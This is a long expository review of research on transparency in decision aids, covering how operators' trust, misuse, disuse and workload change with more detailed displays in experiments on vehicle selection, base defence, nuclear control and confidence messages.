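# Transparency in decision aids: trust, operator workload and adaptive control

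## What a transparent decision aid is, and why trust and workload can conflict

A decision aid recommends an action, and a person, called the operator, makes the final choice. Examples include car navigation and some tools for diagnosing illness and avoiding ship collisions. Researchers also call these systems agents, automation or recommenders. An aid's transparency is how much of its aims, evidence, reasoning and expected outcomes its display shows. Designers add transparency because aids make mistakes, and an operator who sees only a recommendation has little basis for judging whether it is wrong.

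*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) places decision aids in an older scheme that classifies automation by whether it gathers information, analyses it, chooses an action or carries the action out. A decision aid chooses an action and leaves the operator to carry it out. Machines that only gather or analyse information can improve on unaided human performance even when they are right just 70% of the time. Recommendations are more delicate because the operator has to accept or reject them, and their value depends heavily on whether the operator's trust matches the aid's actual reliability.

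### Misuse, disuse and trust

Misuse of a decision aid means accepting its wrong advice, and disuse means rejecting its correct advice. Both terms come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), which applied them to automation of every kind. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) uses them in this narrower sense.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives well-known cases of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed the aircraft. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. These systems were not decision aids in the strict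 sense, because they ran without waiting for anyone's approval, but the human error has the same form, in that people relied on the machine more or less than its abilities justified.

Trust is the operator's willingness to depend on the aid when it could be wrong. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that matters only when there is uncertainty and something to lose, and they separate it from reliance, which is behaviour. People may not use an aid they trust if they have no time to engage it or engaging it isn't worth the effort, and they may follow an aid they distrust if that is the cautious choice. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found fairly low correlations between how far people said they trusted a ship-steering aid and how often they followed it. So compliance, which means agreeing with the aid's recommendation on a given trial, is evidence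 about trust but does not measure it directly.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the aid is in the case at hand. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 45% of the time in fog, and each makes up half the cases. An operator who trusts it at a steady 70% matches its average reliability but relies on it too much in fog and too little in clear weather. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large changes in what the aid can do produce only small changes in trust. Publishing the aid's overall success rate can correct the operator's average level of trust, but the operator needs information about the individual case to tell good advice from bad. A transparent display is one way to provide that information.

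### The three levels of the SAT model

Researchers commonly use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model to decide what such a display should contain. Chen, Procci and colleagues developed it at the US Army Research Laboratory and described it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). They based its structure on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. They asked what an operator would need to see to have that kind of awareness of a machine.

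Level 1 covers the aid's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers projected outcomes, including the chance of success and the uncertainty around the projection. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes how early experiments displayed this information on screen. One aid for routing a convoy displayed only a recommendation to change path. A fuller version added the reason, dense fog in the area. Another aid, which chose between unmanned vehicles, also projected which vehicle would arrive first.

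Unlike Endsley's levels, the SAT levels need not build on each other. Chen and colleagues give the example of an operator in a hurry, who may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, not the reasoning. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a restatement of the model by its originators, describes the levels as independent. Experimenters have mostly added them cumulatively anyway, so that each richer display contains everything in the simpler one. If a display with all three levels beats a display with one, a designer therefore can't tell which part of the added information helped.

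It is also not entirely clear what the model counts as transparency. Chen and colleagues put uncertainty in Level 3, which would make a message such as "80% confident" a form of transparency. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, treat confidence messages as separate from transparency because they give the odds that the advice is right without showing how the aid reached it.

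### Counting right and wrong decisions

To judge a display, one has to count misuse and disuse separately. Chen and colleagues do this with signal detection theory, a method for describing how well an observer separates two kinds of event. Accepting right advice is a hit and rejecting it is a miss. Rejecting wrong advice is a correct rejection and accepting it is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. Disuse lowers the hit rate, and misuse lowers the correct rejection rate. (Where the operator has more than two options there is a further possibility, which is to override wrong advice and then choose something else that is also wrong.)

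The invented figures below describe three operators who each receive 200 recommendations, 140 of them right and 60 wrong.

| Operator | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | All decisions correct | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 112 of 140 | 24 of 60 | 80% | 40% | 68% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| B | 126 of 140 | 15 of 60 | 90% | 25% | 70.5% | 0.61 | −0.98 |
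| C | 126 of 140 | 36 of 60 | 90% | 60% | 81% | 1.53 | −0.51 |

Sensitivity is how well an operator tells right advice from wrong. Response bias is how far the operator leans towards agreeing, whether or not the advice is right. The usual formulas are d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where H is the hit rate (the share of right advice accepted), F is the share of wrong advice accepted, and z converts a proportion into units of the standard normal distribution. A d′ of zero means that the operator accepts wrong advice as readily as right advice. A negative c means that the operator leans towards agreeing.

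Operator B makes more correct decisions overall than operator A but is barely better at telling right advice from wrong. B agrees more often, which raises the number of correct decisions because most of the advice is right. An operator who accepted everything without reading it would score 70%. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy might therefore conclude, wrongly, that B had the better display. Operator C has the same hit rate as B and catches far more of the wrong advice, which is what a transparent display is supposed to achieve. The difference matters in practice because Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note earlier experiments in which richer displays raised hit rates more than correct rejection rates.

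### Workload

Workload is the mental effort a task demands of the operator, relative to what the operator can give. Longo and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, surveyed 68 definitions and found none that is generally accepted. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, group definitions by whether they emphasize the demands of the task, the person's effort, the resulting performance, or some interaction of these. They quote a 1979 definition that measures an operator's effort against "his capacity to expend mental effort". Hart and Staveland (1988), who devised the questionnaire that most workload studies use, define workload as the cost to a person of reaching a given level of performance.

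On either view, workload depends on the operator and the time available as well as the screen. The same seven pictures may be a light load for a practised analyst who has a minute and a heavy one for a novice who has five seconds. More information on the screen does not necessarily mean more work, because it may help with a job the operator has to do anyway.

### The reconnaissance task

A simulated building search by Akash and colleagues at Purdue University in Indiana shows how these quantities interact. Each participant completed three missions, each of which involved searching 15 buildings as fast as possible and marking them safe or unsafe. On average, half of the buildings contained gunmen. Before the participant entered a building, a robot surveyed it and recommended light or heavy armour. The participant then chose which to wear.

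Searching in light armour took 3 seconds if the building was empty. If gunmen were present, the participant was injured and lost another 20 seconds, for a total of 23. Searching in heavy armour always took 7 seconds. The robot was right 70% of the time, and its errors were split equally between false alarms and missed gunmen. Participants did not know this failure rate.

The robot's display differed from mission to mission:

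- At low transparency it showed a verdict, meaning a report that gunmen were present or absent, together with the armour recommendation.
- At medium transparency it added a bar showing the level of danger the robot's sensor had registered, with the threshold above which the robot reported gunmen.
- At high transparency it showed the verdict, the bar and seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could examine for themselves.

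These steps do not match the SAT levels exactly. The verdict and recommendation belong to Level 1, and the bar is closest to Level 2 because it shows part of the reasoning. The thermal images are raw evidence that participants can use to check the robot's conclusion, but they do not explain how the robot reached it. None of the displays shows the projected outcome of each choice. Akash and colleagues treat transparency as the amount and usefulness of the information on the screen, and they say that their levels are only one way to divide it.

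The value of the extra information depends on how much time each choice of armour takes. If p is the chance that gunmen are present, searching a building takes an average of 3 + 20p seconds in light armour and 7 seconds in heavy armour, so light armour saves time only when p is below 20%. When the robot reports that a building is empty, there is a 30% chance that it is wrong, so following its advice to wear light armour takes 9 seconds on average, while ignoring it takes 7. A participant who always followed the robot would spend an average of 120 seconds searching per mission. One who always wore heavy armour would spend 105 seconds, and one who knew whether each building held gunmen would spend 75.

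With only the aid's verdict to go on, the quickest policy is therefore to refuse every recommendation of light armour. That policy has a hit rate of 50% and a correct rejection rate of 50%, which means it has no sensitivity. It would look like gross disuse in a table of counts, but it is a sensible response to an aid that is right 70% of the time when one of its two errors causes such a long delay. Hit rates and correct rejection rates measure only how often errors occur, so anyone judging a display also needs to know how much time each kind of error loses.

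### The supposed conflict

The thermal images can save time compared with always wearing heavy armour, because they can show which buildings really are empty. They can cut the total from 105 to 75 seconds at most, a saving of 2 seconds per building. A participant who spends an average of more than 2 extra seconds per building studying them loses time overall, even if every decision is perfect. A longer response time, the interval between the aid's report and the operator's decision, is therefore a drawback of transparency in this task. Studying the images also takes effort, which may build up into fatigue.

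The general hypothesis is that more information improves the operator's judgement and trust but requires more effort. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise as displays gave operators more to read and process, though they thought a display could save them some effort by doing calculations. Akash and colleagues based their project on the same trade-off, but acknowledged a study that had not found it.

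Transparency should help operators calibrate their trust to the aid's reliability. An operator who can see that an aid is unreliable should trust it less, so a display that lowers trust in this case is working as intended. Chen and colleagues did not expect trust simply to rise with transparency.

Later evidence challenges the claim that transparency adds workload. When Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues pooled their own experiments on choosing unmanned vehicles, operators with more transparent displays decided faster and reported less workload. A dissertation on ship collision avoidance, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, found effects on performance but none on mental workload. One plausible reason is that operators who see only a recommendation and want to check it have to work through the problem themselves, which may take more effort than reading the aid's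 reasoning.

The outcome of this dispute affects what a designer should build. A display's level of transparency can be fixed, adaptable (the operator chooses how much to see) or adaptive (the machine adjusts it automatically). Akash and colleagues set out to build an adaptive display, which would show more when the operator's trust needed correcting and less when the operator was overloaded. Much of the case for an adaptive display depends on detailed displays taking effort to use. If a detailed display adds no workload and does not encourage blind agreement, the designer can leave it on.

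## Deciding how much to show: experiments with fixed displays

If a more detailed display raises both trust and workload, a designer who uses one to increase trust also makes the operator work harder. Researchers have tested for this trade-off mainly with fixed displays. They give operators a sparse display for some trials and a detailed one for others, or give each display to a different group. Then they compare the operators' decisions, response times, and ratings of trust and workload.

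### The origin of the trade-off

*Transparency for future semi-automated systems* (Helldin, 2014) gave early experimental support for the trade-off. Helldin built prototype displays for several kinds of work and tested them with operators. The results suggested that transparency could improve performance and the calibration of trust, but "possibly at the costs of higher workload and longer decision-making times".

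Helldin and colleagues had fighter pilots classify targets using three displays. The first gave a text description of the object and no automated help. The second added the aid's suggested classification. The third also graphed the sensor values the aid had used, with uncertain historical values for comparison. The pilots classified the most targets correctly with the third display and gave it the highest trust ratings, but reported slightly more workload with it.

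That only weakly suggests that seeing an aid's evidence slows people down. The first display had no aid, so comparing it with the third measures the effect of having an aid as well as the effect of seeing its evidence. The pilots were slower with both aided displays than without the aid, so some of the extra time probably came from having a suggestion to consider. The third display also gave them data to interpret themselves, much as the Purdue robot's thermal images did. Reading an explanation of data the aid has already interpreted may take less effort.

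### Two experiments on defending a base

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, found the benefits of transparency without the drawback. Participants directed a team of unmanned vehicles with an aid that offered a recommended plan and a second choice for each mission. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, made the recommended plan wrong. The reasons on the display were always accurate, so participants had to notice that something else they had read made the plan unsuitable.

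Bhaskara describes three display levels, the lowest of which showed only the basic plans. The middle level added the aid's reasoning in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The highest level also showed uncertainty by making the wedges and vehicle icons partly transparent and listing unknowns such as the effect of fog on speed.

The acceptance and rejection rates below come from Bhaskara's account, with the first row calculated from the differences given there. Sensitivity and response bias are approximate because they were calculated with the standard formulas from group averages rather than from each participant's data.

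| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plans | 76% | 55% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 1.57 | −0.34 |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.10 | −0.17 |

Adding the aid's reasoning to the display helped participants accept right plans and reject wrong ones. Adding its uncertainty barely changed how often they accepted right plans, but they rejected many more of the wrong ones. Being told that the aid did not know something may have prompted them to check the plan against their own information.

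Participants trusted the aid's choice of plan more at the highest level of transparency than at the lowest, but their ratings at the middle level did not differ reliably from either. Their trust in the aid's analysis of information did not change, which the researchers had expected because that information was always accurate. Neither questionnaires nor objective measures showed any rise in workload, and response times did not increase.

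Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar base-defence task and again compared basic information, added reasoning and added uncertainty. Participants performed better and calibrated their trust better with the more transparent displays, and they did not report significantly more workload. However, they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. Operators can therefore spend longer on a decision without finding it harder, so a designer who cares about speed can't take an unchanged workload score as proof that a display doesn't slow operators down.

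### When more information stops helping

The fullest display did well in both of these experiments, but other early experiments had less consistent results. In the convoy-routing experiment that Bhaskara reviews, participants also answered messages and watched for threats. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the aid gave its reason for changing route, such as fog. When the aid also stated how old the report of the fog was, most of that improvement disappeared. Participants seem to have been unsure what the report's age implied about the advice.

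In another experiment, participants planning routes for a group of soldiers and a robot used more fuel when the display showed predicted consequences than when it showed only the reasoning. In a third experiment, participants monitoring a robotic squad member were most aware of the situation when the display included predicted outcomes. Adding the robot's uncertainty brought no further improvement, and trust fell back slightly.

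The evidence for adding reasons to a bare recommendation is therefore more consistent than the evidence for any later addition. Showing uncertainty helped participants in Mercado and colleagues' experiment reject wrong plans, but it did not help in the squad experiment.

### Choosing uninhabited vehicles

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run a longer series of experiments using one task. For each mission, a participant chooses between two uninhabited vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. The vehicles differ in how quickly they reach the search area, how easily others could detect them and how much fuel they use. These qualities have different weights in each mission. If the weights are 45%, 45% and 10%, a vehicle that is better on one of the 45% qualities and on the 10% quality wins by 55 to 45.

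Hazards on the map complicate the calculation. A storm in one vehicle's path might add 14 minutes to its journey and make it slower than the other. An aid called the Recommender does the calculation and names the better vehicle, but it sometimes leaves out a hazard or gets its effect wrong, for instance by adding 10 minutes instead of 14. Whether the mistake changes the recommendation depends on the weights. If travel time counts for only 10%, the Recommender may get it wrong and still name the right vehicle.

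In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues divided 193 people into four groups, each of which completed 120 missions. Two groups had a medium-transparency display, which showed the aid's final score for each vehicle on each quality. The other two had a high-transparency display, which also showed the hazards the aid had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. Within each pair, one group's aid was reliable on 65% of missions and the other's on 90%. The researchers told participants whether the aid was "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable", but not the exact rate.

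Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the aid's information was accurate. A response counted as a hit only if both answers were right, which is stricter than the usual definition.

| Measure | Medium transparency | High transparency | Effect size (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 88% | 94% | 0.13 |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds | 0.15 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 | 0.02 |
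| Usability, out of 100 | 60.3 | 64.8 | 0.02 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in a measure that one factor accounts for, after excluding the variation due to the other factors. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. The gains in speed and hit rate were therefore substantial, and the fall in workload was small. Workload scores came from Hart and Staveland's questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX).

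The fuller display may have taken less effort because it made the aid's information easier to check, which everyone had to do. With the medium display, participants had to redo the sums to find an error, whereas with the high display they could compare each number with the hazard on the map. Gegoff and colleagues also give as a possible explanation their use of graphics where earlier experimenters had used text.

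The display's effect on hit rates depended on the aid's reliability. With the medium display, the group using the less reliable aid had a hit rate 1.06 standard deviations lower than the group using the more reliable one (Cohen's d, for which 0.8 counts as large). With the high display, reliability made no significant difference. Participants who could see the aid's working could use its good advice even though the aid was often wrong.

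The high display gave no similar protection against misuse. Its users had a correct rejection rate of 76% with the less reliable aid and 65% with the more reliable one (d = 0.43). The medium display did just as well with the more reliable aid, at 67%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people scrutinize an aid less when it is nearly always right, but they could not confirm this because they did not record where participants looked.

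Participants' trust depended on the aid's reliability, not on the display. On a five-point scale, their average trust was 2.30 for the less reliable aid and 3.14 for the more reliable one. That is a reasonable result if the aim is calibrated trust. The high display improved their use of advice in individual cases without raising their overall trust in the aid.

### Pooling six experiments

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues ran two more experiments with this task, using an aid that was right 80% of the time. The low-transparency display showed only how heavily the aid weighted each quality. The high-transparency display added which vehicle the aid rated better on each quality and how it had calculated the scores. Both experiments also included a condition in which participants chose the transparency level themselves.

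The first experiment, with 73 students, found no difference in sensitivity between the fixed low and high displays. The hit rate rose from 88% to 92% (d = 0.43), but participants also became more inclined to agree with the aid (response bias moved from −0.30 to −0.48, d = 0.54). The researchers suspected that the design had hidden a benefit, because participants saw the hazards and weights for six seconds before the advice appeared, and missions with low and high displays were randomly mixed.

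In the second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers dropped the preview and gave each display its own block of 50 missions. The high display again raised the hit rate (d = 0.46), and this time it also sped up correct decisions (d = 0.27). The overall test for sensitivity just missed significance, as did the direct comparison of trust between the two fixed displays (d = 0.21). Workload ratings, which participants gave after every mission, did not differ reliably.

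The high display seems to have helped only after practice. In the first block of the second experiment, people with the high display did no better than people with the low one. In the third and last block, those with the high display had higher sensitivity (d = 0.60) and decided faster (d = 0.66). A short trial with beginners could therefore lead a designer to reject a display that would help people who had learned to read it.

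Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled the two experiments with four earlier ones from their own programme. They gave more weight to the experiments with more precise estimates and allowed for the true effect to differ from one experiment to another. Across the set, the high display:

- raised the hit rate and sensitivity, but not the correct rejection rate;
- made correct decisions faster;
- lowered perceived workload;
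- raised trust and perceived usability;
- increased the bias towards agreeing with the aid.

The results for workload, trust and usability exclude the first new experiment, because its participants rated the mixed low and high missions together. The result for decision time excludes an earlier experiment in which the researchers controlled how long participants had to decide.

Sensitivity and bias both increased, which can happen when operators accept more correct advice but just as much wrong advice. Suppose the hit rate rises from 88% to 92% while operators still accept 35% of wrong advice. Sensitivity rises from 1.56 to 1.79 because the gap between the two acceptance rates has widened. Response bias moves from −0.40 to −0.51 because operators accept more advice overall. If 80 of every 100 recommendations are right, operators now accept about three more of the right ones but still accept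 seven of the 20 wrong ones, so the higher sensitivity, though real, does not help a designer whose main worry is misuse.

The finding on correct rejections is less precise than the one on hits, because an aid that is right 80% of the time gives wrong advice only ten times in a block of 50. One extra mistake lowers a participant's correct rejection rate by ten percentage points. Even so, six experiments found no overall improvement, and a designer shouldn't assume there is one.

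Mercado and colleagues did find a large improvement in correct rejections. Their aid was wrong much more often, in 37.5% of missions, which may have kept participants alert. Their fullest display also showed where the aid lacked information, while participants using the Western Australian display had to find errors in its calculations on their own. Either difference, or the kind of error involved, could explain the result.

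The pooled result also comes from one research group, one task and mostly novice participants who were still improving when the experiments ended. It is good evidence that a detailed display can reduce workload, but weaker evidence that detailed displays generally do so.

### Risk, time pressure and other tasks

If operators misuse good displays because they stop checking, raising the stakes might make them check more. Loft and colleagues (2023) tested this in a similar vehicle task by cutting participants' bonuses more heavily for mistakes on high-risk missions. Tatasciore and colleagues report that participants in that study verified the advice more often on those missions and rejected more of the wrong advice. In their own first experiment, however, Tatasciore and colleagues used the same incentive and found no effect on accuracy or decision time. Higher stakes may encourage checking,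 but a designer can't rely on them to offset a display that encourages agreement.

Transparency also does not seem to protect operators from other pressures. Tatasciore and colleagues note earlier experiments in which a more transparent display did not offset the harm from severe time pressure or from doing another task at the same time. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* also found that transparency made no significant difference to any measure of performance in a task where the situation changed as participants watched. People using the aid did better than people working alone, but worse than the aid would have done by itself. Most evidence for transparency comes from tasks in which the situation does not change while the operator reads, and it may not apply to operators who have to watch a developing situation.

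### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) give the broadest account of the workload question in their systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They searched three databases for peer-reviewed experiments published between 2000 and early 2021 in safety-critical fields, and kept 17 of the 1,575 separate papers they found. Participants responded to proposals in six of the 17, supervised automation and stepped in when necessary in five, and only monitored automation in the other six.

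Only two of the 17 studies found that transparency increased workload. In one, people monitoring a robotic squad member took longer looks at the display when it held more information. In the other, people supervising a robot gave higher workload ratings, mainly for physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra text. The other studies that reported workload results found no change or a reduction. None of the six studies on responding to proposals, the group closest to decision aids, found a change in workload. In that group, one study found that response times increased, two found that they decreased and one found no difference.

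An experiment that finds no difference in workload may have been too small to detect one. The fall in workload that Gegoff and colleagues observed was about 0.3 standard deviations. By the usual rule of thumb, an experiment comparing two separate groups needs roughly 170 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size in either direction. Experiments that test every participant on every display need fewer, but the samples in the review ranged from 10 to 176 people in total. The review makes a large, general increase in workload unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one.

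Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023) and a review by van de Merwe and colleagues as evidence that transparency can accompany more accurate use of an aid without requiring more time or effort. A meta-analysis combines numerical effect sizes from separate studies. Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis, however, was inconclusive about whether transparency improves performance on average. An average over very different tasks and displays can be uncertain even when some of the displays work well, so this result is compatible with the successful experiments.

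Reviews of the same question can reach different conclusions partly because they include different studies. Van de Merwe and colleagues excluded book chapters and technical reports, and neither of the two cases of increased workload they found is Helldin's experiment with fighter pilots. They also excluded studies that measured only trust, so their review can't settle whether trust and workload rise together. Because many papers reported too few statistics to calculate an average effect, they recorded only whether each study found an increase, a decrease or no difference.

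How effective a display appears also depends on the outcome measured and the baseline used. The Western Australian display appears effective when judged by sensitivity or hit rate, but ineffective when judged by correct rejections. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the fullest display raised the hit rate by 13 percentage points over the basic plans but by only 2 points over the display with reasoning. A review that mixes these comparisons will understate the value of adding some reasoning and overstate the value of adding more to a display that already has it.

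### Evidence from a nuclear control room

Most of this research used students or members of the public. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues, who give details of the displays and results, describe the participants as licensed operators.

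The first two experiments studied automation that controlled individual plant components. The transparent displays showed the automation's activity beside the component it controlled, and the second experiment also used spoken messages. Operators with these displays reported lower workload, responded faster to faults, detected more abnormal conditions and achieved more of their goals. In the second experiment, operators were more aware of the situation when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

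In the third experiment, an automated agent could start up the whole plant from cold while operators monitored it and intervened when it was interrupted. Some operators had separate displays listing the agent's current steps, past actions and any alerts. These displays did not change workload, awareness or goal achievement, but operators who had them detected fewer process deviations and verified less of the system's information than those who had to work out what was happening from the plant's readings.

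Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warned against assuming that the benefits of transparency extend to agent-like automation. In the third experiment, unlike in the others, the agent ran the whole plant and its information was on separate screens. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators may have struggled to watch the agent and the plant together, and that the extra screens drew their attention from the plant, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

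*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* reports another experiment with professionals, in which transparency improved the situation awareness and performance of 34 navigators on a ship collision-avoidance task. Experts supervising a machine can therefore benefit from transparency, so neither their expertise nor their supervisory role alone explains the problem in the control room.

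### Choosing a level

For a decision aid with a single display, the evidence favours showing a recommendation with its reasons over showing the recommendation alone. It does not support adding more information by default. Each further item should help the operator with a judgement they have to make. The size of each hazard did this in the vehicle task, but the age of the weather report apparently did not.

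Whether an item adds workload probably depends on the work it replaces. It can save effort for an operator who would check the advice anyway, but it adds work for one who would otherwise have accepted the advice or who must interpret raw images to benefit from the display. This is an inference from experiments that differed in many other ways, but it explains how the Purdue robot's thermal images could be demanding to study even though detailed displays reduced workload in the vehicle task.

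A designer can estimate how much delay an improvement in decisions is worth. For each recommendation, the average time saved is:

r × ΔH × D + (1 − r) × ΔR × M − Δt

Here r is the share of advice that is right, and ΔH and ΔR are the increases in the hit rate and the correct rejection rate. D is the time lost by rejecting right advice, M is the time lost by accepting wrong advice, and Δt is the extra time the operator spends deciding.

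If rejecting a right plan wastes 10 seconds and accepting a wrong one wastes 60, Mercado and colleagues' results suggest that adding the reasoning is worthwhile when it delays each decision by less than about 3.4 seconds. Adding uncertainty as well is worthwhile if it adds no more than another 3.3 seconds. If accepting a wrong plan also wastes only 10 seconds, these limits fall to about 1.1 and 0.7 seconds. The case for the fullest display therefore depends largely on how much harm misuse does.

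In the Western Australian results, ΔR is about zero, so all of the benefit comes from a better hit rate and faster decisions. That may be enough where operators often reject good advice. Where accepting bad advice could cause an accident, the designer needs evidence that operators catch more of it with the new display, which requires testing them with enough wrong recommendations to find out.

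## Deciding what to show and in what form

Two displays can show the same facts but require very different amounts of work from the operator. Suppose one vehicle needs 30 minutes to reach its destination, a storm on its path adds 14, and another vehicle needs 40. If these figures are scattered across a map, the operator has to notice the storm, work out which vehicle it affects, add 14 to 30 and compare the total with 40. If a chart shows one bar at 44 minutes and another at 40, the operator only has to compare them.

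The chart makes choosing easier, but an operator who doubts the 44 still has to redo the sum to check it. Putting the storm's symbol and "+14" above the bar adds to the screen but saves the operator that work. An item saves work when it does a calculation for the operator, and adds work when the operator has to read it and reconcile it with something else.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested displays like these on 142 students with the Western Australian vehicle task. One group saw only the map and the weights. A second also saw the aid's final scores as bars, and a third saw the working behind the scores as well. The figures below are averages over missions with and without a recommendation.

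| Display | Time for a correct decision | Workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Map and weights | 14.2 seconds | 51.3 |
| Map, weights and final scores | 19.9 seconds | 59.3 |
| Map, weights, final scores and working | 15.7 seconds | 52.9 |

Participants who saw the scores without the working were the slowest and reported the most workload. Adding the working made correct decisions 4.2 seconds faster (d = 0.80) and cut workload by 6.4 points (d = 0.48). Transparency therefore appears to slow people down when the baseline is the bare map, but to speed them up when the baseline is the scores alone.

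The comparison with the bare map is not quite fair, however. Only the participants who saw bars had to report after each choice whether the aid's information was accurate, and they probably checked it while they were choosing.

### Text and graphics

Gegoff and colleagues again credit the format, because the aid showed its working in simple symbols, whereas some earlier vehicle displays had used written explanations or complicated graphics. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* suggests a similar explanation for why a written reason for suspecting a ship did so little for performance. People may ignore a printed explanation that is hard to read, and reading it uses attention they need for the task.

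Neither experiment tests whether graphics make a display easier to use than text does. Gegoff and colleagues used graphics for both the scores and the working, so a switch from text to graphics can't explain why one display was easier than the other. The ship experiment had no graphical version of the reason. A direct test would give one group the facts in words and another group the same facts in symbols, with the same aid and task.

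Text can also add little to the operator's workload. In the convoy-routing experiment in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), adding a few written words of explanation to each recommendation produced no significant change in overall workload. The words named a hazard that the operator could look up straight away. The main advantage of a symbol may be similar. The storm on the chart looks like the storm on the map, so the operator can match them at a glance. If that is right, a designer gains little by replacing text with icons that the operator has to decode.

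### Reasons without a recommendation

A recommendation may discourage operators from studying the reasons shown with it. Some researchers therefore propose leaving out the recommendation, so that the aid shows only its analysis and the operator decides. Gegoff and colleagues tested this by giving every participant 60 missions with a recommendation, which was right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without one.

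Without a recommendation, participants were slightly better at judging whether the aid's information was accurate (94% against 93% with one), which suggests that they studied it more closely. However, their vehicle choices were less accurate (85% against 89%), and correct decisions took longer (17.4 seconds against 16.1).

The bars improved accuracy when shown with a recommendation, and participants who had both chose correctly 91% of the time (d = 0.50 compared with the bare map). Without a recommendation, the bars did not reliably change accuracy, and they raised workload (d = 0.44). However, a direct test of whether the recommendation changed the bars' effect on accuracy was not significant. It is safer to conclude that removing the recommendation reduced accuracy somewhat, with no compensating benefit. The result might differ for an aid that was wrong more often.

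### Stating how confident the aid is

A message such as "60% confident" takes almost no time to read, but it helps only if it improves what the operator does next. Suppose the operator has nothing else to go on. Let p be the chance that the advice is right, with M and D again the time lost by accepting wrong advice and by rejecting right advice. Accepting then loses (1 − p) × M seconds on average, and rejecting loses p × D. Accepting is better when:

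p > M / (M + D)

If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, the operator should accept any advice that is more than 50% likely to be right, whether the message reads 60% or 90%. If accepting wrong advice wastes 60 seconds and rejecting right advice wastes 10, the threshold is 86%, so the operator should accept the advice at 90% and reject it at 60%.

Tatasciore and colleagues tested messages about the aid's confidence in the vehicle task with 131 students, 67 of whom saw the messages. The aid was right 60% of the time when it was "somewhat confident" and 90% of the time when it was "highly confident". The researchers explained these figures during training. If both kinds of error mattered equally to participants, neither message alone was a reason to reject the advice, though the weaker one was a reason to check it.

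Participants responded to the messages. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of the wrong advice (74% against 64%) but accepted less of the right advice (87% against 91%). They also took longer over correct decisions (12.0 seconds against 10.3) and reported a higher workload. They became more reluctant to agree, but not reliably better at telling right advice from wrong. The group averages work out at about 85 correct decisions in 100 with the messages and 84 without, and no measure differed reliably between the groups. Showing the aid's working did not help participants make better use of a low-confidence message.

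McGuirl and Sarter's earlier experiment on in-flight icing, which Tatasciore and colleagues discuss, had a better result. They gave pilots an aid that was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% when it was low. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. With an aid like that, rejecting all low-confidence advice is a good rule, and some of the pilots reported using it.

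In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues gave half of 56 students a percentage with each of the ship-steering aid's recommendations. The percentages made no reliable difference to compliance, safety or trust. The aid's advice on turning was right 59% of the time on the hardest problems and always right on the easiest, but the percentages ran only from 65% to 80%, so participants could not have learned from them that some of the advice was certain to be right.

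People who saw percentages accepted 61% of the wrong advice on turning, compared with 51% for the others. Each person received only eight such recommendations, too few to tell whether the difference was real. Pharmer and colleagues did not measure workload.

### Showing one goal or every possibility

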